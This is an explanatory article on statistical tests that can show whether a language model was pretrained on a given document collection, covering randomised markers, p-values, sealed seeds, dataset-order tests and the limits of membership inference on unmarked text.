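# Statistical tests for whether a document collection was used to pretrain a language model, and the limits of non-random copyright traps

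## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first and largest stage of building one is pretraining, in which the program processes a vast body of text, much of it copied from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict that text better. Few developers say exactly which texts they used, so writers and publishers often cannot tell whether their work was included. Researchers have proposed statistical tests that try to determine this from the finished model's behaviour.

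Suppose the editor of a news site with 300 articles suspects that a developer pretrained a model on them. The developer does not publish its training data, and when the editor types in the opening of an article, the model does not reproduce the rest.

Recitation would have been strong evidence of training. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) point out in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* that a key piece of evidence in The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI is ChatGPT's ability to reproduce long passages of old articles, but that most training text can't be reproduced this way. A large newspaper's articles may appear in many copies on the web, while a small site's usually do not. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment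 motion* (2026). That is a defendant's count, but even if the true number were many times higher, the editor could conclude very little from the model's failure to recite the articles.

### What the editor can learn from the law

Disclosure rules give the editor some leads. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks larger providers to list the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by the amount of content taken, but not individual works. For unlisted domains, it only recommends that providers answer rightholders who enquire. Providers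 have fallen short even of this, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found none that named the specific websites it crawls. California's AB 2013 (text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024) has required a high-level summary on twelve topics since January 2026, but not a list of works. The developer xAI is challenging that law. The appeals court heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty remains in force meanwhile, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

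Litigants can obtain much more. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, under a security protocol. In the New York cases, the court upheld orders for 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a further order for 88 million. But these orders went to parties who had already sued, and a site with 300 articles needs some evidence before it sues. Proof of training also would not win the case by itself. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York has yet to rule on whether such training is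 fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

### Loss, perplexity and memorisation

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, or single characters. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

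The loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ it is

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

where p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a headline has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If further training raised all three probabilities to 1/2, the loss would fall to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

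For these tests, memorisation means a drop in loss caused by training on the text itself. The drop can be far too small for the model to recite any of the text. A low loss alone does not show memorisation, because any competent model has a low loss on a predictable sentence. The tester also has to know how low the loss would have been without training on the text.

A model memorises text better when the training data repeats it more often, and larger models memorise better than smaller ones. Earlier work summarised by Wei and colleagues found that a model's loss on a random string falls when a training batch contains the string, then gradually rises over batches that do not. Large models commonly go through their data about once, in large batches, so they will not retain a document word for word if it occurs only once or twice. Memorisation can require many copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues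 (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, placed made-up passages in books used to train a fairly small model, CroissantLLM. They could not detect passages repeated 100 times, but had some success with long ones repeated 1,000 times. Each article on the news site may occur once in the training data, but a string that the editor adds to every article would occur 300 times.

### Errors, and why an accuser must limit one of them

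Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether its training data contained a given text. It becomes a statistical test once the tester states a null hypothesis, the assumption they will reject if the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the site's articles.

The null hypothesis needs careful definition because nobody outside the company knows what the rest of the training data looked like. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define it with an imagined coin toss. The developer has collected a dataset that includes the articles. If the coin lands heads, the developer deletes them and trains on what remains, and if it lands tails, the developer trains on everything. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed heads. Other pages that quote or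 discuss the articles stay in the data either way, so a model can know a good deal about a story without having trained on the site's version of it.

The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the editor's test gives a p-value of 0.01, a model that never trained on the articles would produce a result at least this extreme at most one time in a hundred. The probability that the developer used the articles also depends on how plausible the suspicion was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that probability is 99%.

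A test's false-positive rate is the probability that it indicates training on the collection when there was none. Its power is the probability that it detects training that did take place. If the editor decides in advance to accuse only when a valid p-value is 0.01 or less, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. This does not guarantee high power, and a test with a strict threshold may miss most of the models that were trained on the articles.

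Papers on membership inference often report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen member, meaning a text from the training data, scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC sums up performance over all possible thresholds, and this makes it a poor guide for an accuser. Consider two invented tests:

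- In test A, half the members score above every non-member, and the other half look just like non-members.
- In test B, half the non-members score below every member, and the other half look just like members.

Tests A and B both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false-positive rate of 1%, test A detects about half the members and test B about 2% of them. Test B is almost useless for showing that a text was in the training data, though it is good at ruling texts out.

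Average accuracy misleads in a similar way. Suppose the editor tests 100 models, 5 of which trained on the articles, with a test that is right 90% of the time whether or not a model trained on them. It will flag four or five of those 5, but also nine or ten of the other 95, so about two in three accusations would be false. A test that misses half of the real cases but has a false-positive rate of 1% would flag two or three models correctly and about one wrongly. The second test detects fewer real cases, but its accusations are much more likely to be correct.

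For this reason, Zhang and colleagues put the burden on the accuser, who has to convince a judge or another third party that the test would rarely give a positive result for an innocent developer. A high success rate in a laboratory does not establish this, because researchers there know what went into training and can train further models without the text in question. The editor cannot do either with a commercial model, and so needs a limit on the false-positive rate that holds without knowledge of the training data, which a marker drawn at random before publication can provide.

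### Two levels of access

The calculations a tester can make depend on how much of the model the developer exposes. With grey-box access, the tester can obtain token probabilities and, where needed, the tokenizer, but not the model's weights (its internal numbers). This access is enough to calculate a loss. With black-box access, the tester sees only the text the model generates, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

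The literature does not use "grey-box" and "black-box" consistently. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "grey-box" for access to limited internal information and "black-box" for queries alone. But Wei and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues use "black-box" for tests that read token probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues use it for tests based on the loss. By the definitions above, all of these tests are grey-box. The "black-box" label could mislead readers, because a chat window is not enough to run these tests. Wei and colleagues say so in their discussion of limitations, and add that some commercial interfaces make the probabilities hard to get.

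### Why test a collection, and where the idea of marking it comes from

Wei and colleagues give two reasons why it is better for the editor to ask about all 300 articles together than about a single one. First, the articles on a news site are all reachable from one place, so a crawler collecting training data will typically copy many of them or none. Whether the developer used the site therefore has a fairly clear answer, and a faint trace in each article can add up over the whole collection. Second, the owner controls the public version and can change it before anyone copies it.

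Such a change, made so that the owner can later detect training on the collection, is called a marker. The owner must add it before a crawler copies the collection. If the developer copied the 300 articles before they were marked, a marker added afterwards can't help detect training on that copy. It can only help with models whose developers collect the site again.

Publishers of reference works used markers to detect copying long before language models existed. Meeus and colleagues recall that map-makers drew streets and towns that did not exist, and that dictionaries included made-up names. If an invented town appeared on a competitor's map, the copying was obvious without statistics, because the competitor could hardly have found the town anywhere else. A language model blends its sources and may never print the invented name, so the text's owner has to look for a small shift in probabilities.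 Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues faced the same difficulty with image classifiers in *Radioactive data* (2020). They altered training images with random perturbations and used a hypothesis test to detect whether a model had trained on them, according to Wei and colleagues' summary.

In 2024, researchers applied both approaches to language models. Meeus and colleagues borrowed the map-makers' term "copyright trap" for a marker made of invented text that is inserted into a document, usually many times. Wei and colleagues proposed the data watermark, a marker picked from a known set using a secret random seed. ("Watermark" also has an older use in this field, for signals that identify text as machine-written.) The editor could put either one into the next 300 articles, and a reader might not be able to tell them apart. They differ in how the owner chose the inserted text, and the false-positive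 rate depends on that choice.

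## How a random choice before publication limits false accusations

The editor cannot retrain a commercial model but can control how the marker is chosen. If a program picks the marker at random from a large set before publication, every marker in the set is equally likely to appear on the site. A model whose training data never contained the published marker will rank it above the others only by chance, and the editor can calculate the probability of that happening.

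Wei and colleagues build their test from a random seed, a rule that turns any seed into a marked collection, and a score that measures memorisation. For the news site it would run as follows:

1. The editor draws a secret seed, which is a long random number, and a program turns it into a string of 20 random characters.
2. The program adds this string to all 300 articles, hidden in the code of each page, and the editor publishes them.
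3. Once the developer has released a model, the editor computes the model's loss on the string.
4. The editor draws many more seeds, turns them into strings with the same program, and computes the model's loss on each. These strings are the controls, meaning markers that the editor could have published but did not.
5. The editor sorts all the strings from lowest loss to highest and reports the position of the published one.

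Statisticians call this a randomisation test because its p-value comes from the random draw of the marker, not from assumptions about the model. If the marker changes the articles' wording or spelling instead of adding a string, each control is a version of the text that another seed would have produced.

### The lemma and its proof

Let X be the set of possible markers and |X| the number of markers in it. Suppose the editor draws one marker from X, with the same probability for each, and the model does not depend on which one came out. The rank of the published marker is its position when the model's losses on all the markers in X run from lowest to highest. Ties count against the editor, so a marker that shares its loss with two others takes the worst of the three positions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any whole number k,

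P(rank ≤ k) ≤ k / |X|

We can prove this by first considering a single finished model. Its losses on the markers in X determine their ranks, and at most k markers can have rank k or better. The editor was equally likely to draw any of the |X| markers, so the probability of having drawn one with rank k or better is at most k/|X|. Training also involves chance, so the developer might have ended up with a different model, but the same limit holds for every possible model. The overall probability is an average over those models, so it is also at most k/|X|.

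The proof needs independence because it holds the model fixed and treats every marker in X as equally likely to have been drawn. If the developer had trained on the marker, knowing the model would give us information about which one the editor drew, so the markers would no longer be equally likely. The test is designed to detect this dependence.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the provider makes an accusation only when the published number ranks among the best ten million of the billion possible numbers, its false-positive rate is at most 1%.

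An odd model may seem to defeat this. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that never trained on a certain text but, through some accident of training, has a one-in-two chance of giving it a loss of 0, while all other unseen texts get a loss of 1. A tester who compares that text with the others and treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training will estimate a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate is one half. Adding more comparison texts won't reveal the problem, because it affects only this one text.

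Now suppose the odd text is one of 1,000 possible markers, and the editor will accuse if the published marker ranks in the top ten. Even if the odd marker ranks first, the top ten still contain only ten markers, so the editor has at most a 1% chance of having drawn one of them. If the editor happened to draw the odd marker, a false accusation would be likely, and nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. The lemma limits the chance of a false accusation as calculated before the draw.

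The same reasoning covers markers made by rewording the text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, prove a version for randomly chosen pairs of words, and point out that it holds for any model architecture, training procedure or method of generating text. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) describes the problem as a game between a data owner, who may alter her data before release, and a model owner, who may collect it. It also proposes a test based on randomisation.

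### From a complete ranking to 999 controls

If each of the 20 characters can take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ possible strings, far too many to score. The editor scores a random sample of B controls instead and counts how many do at least as well as the published marker, meaning that their loss is as low or lower. If b controls do so, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

Suppose the editor scores 999 controls and six do at least as well as the published string. The p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.007.

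This test is valid because the same program produced all 1,000 strings in the same way, and under the null hypothesis the model has no connection with any of them. The published string and its controls are then exchangeable, meaning that each was equally likely to hold any rank. The probability that the published string is among the best seven is therefore at most 7 in 1,000. This version of the test doesn't require every possible string to be equally likely, as long as the controls come from the same distribution as the published string.

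The p-value can never be zero, because the published string is always on the list. With 999 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,000. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that reporting b/B, the share of controls that did at least as well as the published string, produces too many false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 5%, a tester who uses b/B will reject a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. Phipson and Smyth found the error widespread in genetics. If researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect, and no correction for the number of tests can remove a zero. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and proofs for the formula (b + 1)/(B + 1).

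Wei and colleagues describe their p-value as an estimate of how often a random seed scores better than the published one. Taken literally, that estimate is zero whenever the published marker beats all the controls, so an editor who follows their method should add one to both the numerator and the denominator. The editor should also choose the number of controls beforehand and draw them only once. A second set of 999 might easily contain four or nine strings that do as well as the published one, and redrawing until the count looks good makes the p-value invalid.

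### When the marker beats every control

With 999 controls, the p-value is 0.001 whenever the published string has a lower loss than every control, no matter how much lower. Wei and colleagues often got this result, so they also report a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the loss on the published string and the average loss on the controls. For example, if the controls have an average loss of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a published string with a loss of 5.7 has a z-score of −3, and one with a loss of 5.0 has a z-score of −10. Both have the same p-value, but the model memorised the second much more strongly.

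Z-scores are useful for comparing markers, but converting one into a probability requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Wei and colleagues equate a z-score of −2 with a p-value of about 0.05, which assumes that the control losses roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. They found this approximately true when they checked, but note that the losses on neighbouring tokens may not be independent. The assumption matters most in the extreme tail, where a check on a limited sample provides little evidence. Under a normal curve, a z-score of −10 has a probability below 10⁻²². Without any assumption about shape, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the probability is at most 1/101, or about 1%. An editor who wants to report a p-value below 0.001 can do so more reliably by scoring more controls than by assuming a normal curve.

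The idea of ranking a random string against its alternatives comes from privacy research. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) inserted random sequences, which they called canaries, into training data to help developers find out whether their models memorised rare secrets such as card numbers. In one experiment, they trained a small model on financial news containing the canary "The random number is 281265017" and then compared all billion possible nine-digit endings. The inserted number had the lowest log-perplexity, 14.63 (here the total negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). The runner-up, at 18.56, differed from it by one digit.

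They summarised such results as exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

where R is the set of possible canaries. The maximum for nine digits is about 30. Each additional unit of exposure halves the share of possible canaries that rank as well or better, so that share is 2 to the power of minus the exposure. This is the same fraction, rank divided by the size of the set, that appears in the lemma. An exposure of 10 therefore corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000, and for a canary that was never in the training data, exposure exceeds 10 only about that often.

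A canary can rank first even if the model never generates it. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely next character after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to detect weak memorisation, and separately measures whether the model can produce the secret.

Ranking can fail to detect a string even when it appears many times. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by inserting canaries into a training set of about a billion sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and the model showed no measurable memorisation of very rare canaries. It was tiny compared with current models, which would probably have memorised more.

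### What must be true for the bound to hold

The editor has to draw the controls exactly as they drew the published marker. If the program discards strings containing a swear word and draws again, it must do the same for the controls. If the editor looks over ten candidate strings and publishes the one they like best, no program can reproduce that choice, so the controls no longer represent what the editor might have published. A hand-picked trap fails for this reason, however strange or original its text.

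The editor also needs to keep the seed secret and not reveal which part of the public page is the marker. A developer who knows the string can delete it and keep the articles, which leaves the test with no power. Someone who wants to embarrass the developer could paste the string into other pages, and a model could then learn it without training on the news site. The controls should stay offline too, because a model trained on them will rank them higher, making the published marker harder to detect.

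The lemma requires a model that did not train on the marked articles to be independent of the marker. Publication can break this independence if other people quote or discuss the marker and the model trains on what they write. Zhang and colleagues recommend a random-looking string that carries no information and that only a crawler is likely to read. An invented fact is riskier because readers may repeat it, as they do the names of characters in popular novels.

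Finally, the editor has to choose the test in advance. Suppose they calculate the loss on the whole string, on its second half, and on the string plus the preceding sentence, then report only the lowest p-value. With a 1% threshold, these three tests can produce a false-positive rate of up to 3%.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang show that their guarantee still holds if the tester chooses a detection threshold after seeing the suspect model's output, as long as the choice doesn't use the secret key. The editor could therefore give an outside expert all 1,000 strings in random order, without saying which one appeared on the site. The editor would identify the published string only after the expert had tried different scores on the suspect model and chosen one.

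### Copies on other people's pages

A low p-value is evidence that the marker reached the model, but it does not show how it got there. A news aggregator may have reposted the articles with the hidden string intact, and the developer may have copied the aggregator without visiting the editor's site.

Reposts that carry the marker affect which null hypothesis the editor can reject. In the imagined coin toss of Zhang and colleagues, the developer removes the editor's articles when the coin lands heads and trains on everything else. If the remaining data includes reposts with the marker, the model still depends on the marker, and the lemma does not apply. The hypothesis that the editor can reject with a known error rate is therefore that no text carrying or influenced by the marker was in the training data.

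The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, contain a fixed identifying string so that developers can filter them out of training data. The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several leading models have reproduced this string, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model would not produce a long random string by chance, so the string must have been in the training data. But it also appears in other benchmarks and in blog posts about testing, so reproducing it does not prove that a developer trained on the BIG-bench files.

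The editor can reduce the uncertainty by regularly searching the web for the string and keeping dated records of where it appears. If the site also supplies articles to licensed partners, each partner could receive a separately drawn marker, so that a detection would suggest which route the text took. Neither measure distinguishes a direct copy of the public page from a copy of an unnoticed repost. This distinction may matter little if the complaint is that the developer used the text at all, but it may matter a good deal if the complaint is that the developer's crawler ignored the site's instructions.

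### Sealing the seed

A developer may suspect that an editor cheated to get a low p-value. After the model's release, a dishonest editor could score a million random strings, add the one with the lowest loss to the site and claim that it had been there for years. *MeMark* (2026), a paper on marks embedded in models rather than in text, shows how well this kind of fraud can work. In one test, a key chosen in advance matched 16 of 32 bits of a model's output, as expected by chance, while a key chosen after inspecting the same model matched all 32.

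The editor can prevent this by committing to the seed before publication. The editor puts the seed and the marking program in a file, adds a random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and computes a cryptographic hash of the file. The hash is a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly recover the file from it or find a different file with the same hash. An independent service records the hash with a date. When the dispute arises, the editor reveals the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the recorded one.

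The file should contain more than the seed. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which deals with ownership disputes over graph neural networks, not language models, recommends sealing the detection method, the threshold, the procedure for calculating chance results and the rule for combining several keys. It also advises auditors to consider training records, licences and other evidence of origin alongside the statistical result.

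A timestamp prevents false accusations by anyone who needs to see the model before inventing a marker. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) makes this point about stolen models, but concentrates on the harder problem of accusers who prepare their false claims in advance. A dishonest editor could do this in two ways. The first is to seal a hundred seeds, use them all, and reveal only the one that ranks best. *MeMark* warns that registering many keys raises the chance of an accidental match, so the editor should disclose how many seeds they sealed and correct for that number. The second is to seal a marker that was never random, such as the same letter repeated 20 times, which most models will predict more easily than random characters. The timestamp doesn't prove that the editor chose the string at random. One way to prevent this trick is to compute the marker from the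 sealed seed and a public random number that does not exist yet, such as the result of next week's lottery.

### Reading the p-value

Suppose the editor tests 20 models at a threshold of 5%, and none of their developers used the articles. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 models the threshold becomes 0.0025, so the editor's result of 0.007 no longer passes. With only 99 controls, the p-value could not fall below 0.01, so the editor could never pass the corrected threshold, however strongly a model had memorised the string.

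Tests of one string on 20 models are unlikely to be fully independent, because some random strings are easier to predict than others, and the same strings will tend to be easier for models trained on similar web text. The chance of at least one false alarm may then be lower than 64%, but false alarms will tend to occur together. The Bonferroni correction remains valid. However, the editor should not treat a low rank in a second model as independent confirmation of the first result, especially if both models come from the same developer. A string drawn separately for a later batch of articles would give better confirmation.

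Multiple testing can also produce false positives when each website runs only one test. If 10,000 websites each test the same innocent developer's model at a 1% threshold, about 100 will get a positive result.

The other limit concerns what the editor believed beforehand. Suppose that, before testing, the editor put the probability that the developer used the articles at 0.2. The test has a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the probability of training after a positive result is

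(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.12 / 0.128 ≈ 0.94

A positive result is 60 times as likely if the developer used the articles than if they did not, so it raises the odds of use from 1:4 to 15:1. If the prior probability were only 0.02, the same result would raise it to about 0.55. A negative result lowers the editor's prior probability from 0.2 to about 0.09, but it does not clear the developer, because a test with a power of 0.6 misses four in ten cases where the articles were used.

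The random draw guarantees the false-positive rate of 0.01, but not the prior or the power. The prior is a judgement, and the editor has to estimate the power from experiments on other models, which may have memorised more or less than this one. The editor can therefore defend the p-value in court more easily than the posterior probability of 0.94.

### Testing the order of a dataset

The order of the entries in a dataset can sometimes serve as the random choice. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this order to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark, a set of questions that researchers use to compare models. If the questions were published in random order, a model that never trained on the file should not tend to give that order a higher probability than other orders. The tester computes the probability the model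 gives to the whole file as published and to many shuffled versions, then calculates a p-value from the published version's rank with the same formula as before.

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues inserted ten shuffled test sets into about 20 billion tokens of text, between 1 and 100 times each. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on that text. All seven sets inserted at least ten times reached the lowest p-value possible with 100 shuffles, about 0.01. The three sets inserted once had p-values of 0.10, 0.49 and 0.54. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

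They also devised a version that can produce much smaller p-values. The tester divides the file into 50 blocks, compares the published order in each block with the average of its shuffled orders, and uses a t-test to check whether the 50 differences are above zero on average. For one set inserted ten times, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. As with z-scores, such a small p-value depends on additional assumptions. The proof treats the questions as independent draws from one distribution, and with a limited number of blocks the guarantee is only approximate.

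The larger risk is that the published order was never random. The MMLU benchmark consists of 57 files on different subjects. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of these files because the test flagged two models, one of them older than the benchmark, that could not have trained on them. Something about the order in those files probably made it easier to predict. Oren and colleagues urge dataset creators to shuffle their files before release, which makes the order a randomly drawn marker, and to say publicly that they have done so.

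*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to several models with a strict threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination in all but one. A strict threshold makes false positives from chance less likely, but it doesn't prevent those caused by a non-random order. One of the flagged datasets, XQuAD, contains groups of questions about the same paragraph. Keeping these questions together could make the original order easier to predict, even for a model that had never trained on it.

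An order test suits the news site poorly because its articles appeared in date order and later ones refer to earlier ones. The editor could publish an archive file in random order, but Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang note that the method fails if the developer shuffles the data before training, as developers routinely do with separate web pages.

### One random choice for each document

The editor could also make a separate random choice for every article. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, prepare two marked versions of each item, toss a fair coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other hidden. Later they use the model to score how likely each version is to be a training example. Under the null hypothesis, the model's scores don't depend on the coin toss, so the published version gets the higher score with probability 1/2.

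For the news site, the program would generate two random strings per article and publish one. The editor would then count how often the published string has the lower loss. If the developer did not use the articles, the count behaves like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a fair coin, so it will be around 150, and the chance of 171 or more is just under 1%. The editor does not need any other controls. The p-value can be extremely small if the published string has the lower loss in nearly every pair.

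A single string repeated on every page involves only one random draw, although its 300 copies give the model many opportunities to memorise it. The paired design has 300 draws, but each string may occur only once in the training data, so the editor depends on a slight preference that adds up across many pairs. If the model favours the published string in 60% of pairs, the editor will reach 171 about 87% of the time. At 55% the power falls to about 26%, and at 52% to about 5%. Detecting a 52% preference with 80% power would take roughly 6,300 articles.

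Huang, Gong and Reiter tested image classifiers and detected the use of marked images in all 20 runs when those images made up 10% of the training data. They had no false detections in 20 runs without marked images. At 1%, they detected the marked images in only 8 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Those classifiers went through their training data 80 times, whereas a large language model may process most of its data once, so its preference in each pair will probably be much weaker.

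Their method also lets the tester stop early, which is useful when each query costs money. An editor who checked an ordinary p-value after every pair and stopped at the first one below 1% would raise too many false alarms. Huang, Gong and Reiter avoid this by using a confidence interval that remains valid however often the tester checks it, and *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) develops this approach further. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a related design for checking a developer's privacy protections, in which a coin toss decides whether each example goes into the training data and an auditor's correct guesses are counted. That design requires control over the training data, which the editor does not have, but the editor can make a similar random choice without the developer's cooperation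 by picking at random which string from each pair to publish.

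## Why collections published without a marker are hard to test

Most text on the web carries no marker, because its owners published it before they had any reason to add one. If the editor's 300 articles went online without a marker, there are no controls to rank them against. The editor must instead show that the model's loss on the articles is lower than it would have been without training on them, and nobody outside the company can measure what the loss would have been.

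### The model that nobody outside can train

Zhang and colleagues formalize their coin toss as two hypotheses. Let D₁ be the developer's dataset including the articles, x, and D₀ the same dataset without them. The training procedure is the same for both.

H₀ (null hypothesis): the developer trained the model f on D₀, without x

H₁ (alternative): the developer trained the model f on D₁, with x

Without this definition, "the model did not train on the articles" could cover any training set that lacks x, even one full of near-copies of x, and a test's error rate would depend on which set was used.

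The editor chooses a score T, such as the loss, and a set S of values that will lead to an accusation. The false-positive rate is then

FPR = P[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f varies over models trained on D₀

Here the articles stay fixed and the model varies. To estimate this probability, someone would have to repeat the developer's training run many times without the articles and count how many of the resulting models the test flags as trained on them. The editor has neither the developer's data nor the money to do this.

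What the editor does have is one finished model and plenty of other texts. Many published methods therefore keep the model fixed and vary the text:

P[T(f, x′) ∈ S], where x′ varies over texts that the model has never seen

The two probabilities can be far apart. For the odd model from the previous section, which Zhang and colleagues call the "bad" model, the first is 1/2, because half of all training runs without x would lead to a false accusation, while the estimate from other unseen texts is 0.

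By the lemma in the previous section, ranking the articles among the comparison texts would avoid this problem if the articles were a random draw from the same set. They were not drawn at random, so the editor can only look for comparison texts so similar to the articles that a random draw might have produced either group.

### Newer texts

Texts written after the developer stopped collecting data are obvious candidates for comparison because the model cannot have trained on them, they are plentiful, and anyone can check their dates. But they also differ from older texts in ways unrelated to training.

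In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested whether members and non-members in eight datasets could be told apart without using a language model's scores. One dataset, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia articles on events before 2017 as members and articles on events from 2023 onwards as non-members. The best published test detected 43.2% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same rate, a method that looked only at the dates mentioned in each text detected 52.3%, and a simple classifier that counted words detected 94.7%. Such "blind" methods beat the best reported result on all eight datasets.

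Success on these datasets is no evidence that the published tests detect anything other than differences in date and topic, although they may. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, examined Min-K%, a popular score that averages the loss over only the least predictable tokens in a text. Its AUC on WikiMIA was close to 0.7. They then replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on, so that neither group contained training data. The AUC was still 0.7. An editor who compared old articles with new ones in this way could easily accuse a developer who had trained on neither.

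When researchers remove the differences between the groups, membership tests on a single text detect little. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and training order are public. It took copies of the models saved partway through training and compared text they had already processed with text they had not yet reached. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups differed only by chance. Across six membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the highest AUC was 0.513, which is indistinguishable from chance at that sample size. Wang and colleagues note that much stronger tests have since succeeded on pretrained models, but those tests require pretraining many reference models, which the editor cannot do.

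The developer could also challenge such evidence in court without knowing how the test works. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which the accuser presents items that a test has identified as training data. The developer then finds close lookalikes that were certainly not in the training data and asks the judge to run the test on them. Rezaei and Liu found that the false-positive rate on such lookalikes could be several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They compare this with DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the chance of an accidental match within the relevant population. For the news site, the relevant comparison would be other reports of the same events, not web text in general.

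### Texts from just before and just after the cutoff

A narrower time window should make the groups more alike. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment on OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data ran to February 2023. The experiment compared scientific papers posted on arXiv that month with papers posted in March.

Das and colleagues found that even papers from consecutive months differed in wording. The March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a term linked to a conference deadline. Using word choice alone, they detected 2.7% of the February papers at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best test with access to the model detected 2.5%. Both figures are small, and the two groups were much more alike than those in WikiMIA, but word choice alone could still account for the test's success.

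Matching also restricts what the editor can test. If the 300 articles appeared over five years, only about five fall in any one month. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI has acknowledged using some data from after its official cutoff. They also warn that a developer may have copied different sources at different times. If the crawler last visited the news site a year before the cutoff, none of the articles from the final month were in the training data, and testing those articles would not reveal that the earlier ones were used. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorised them.

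### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggest comparing published articles with their earlier drafts. A draft has the same author and subject as the published version and was written in the same week, which avoids the problem of comparing texts from different periods. If a draft never left the newsroom, no crawler can have copied it.

Comparing a model's loss on the published version and on unpublished drafts is a weak test because editors do not choose at random which draft to publish. The final version is usually more complete and better edited, so a model may give it a lower loss without having trained on it. An editor could avoid this by writing two equally good versions and tossing a coin to decide which to publish, but that would not be enough if other people read and discuss the published version.

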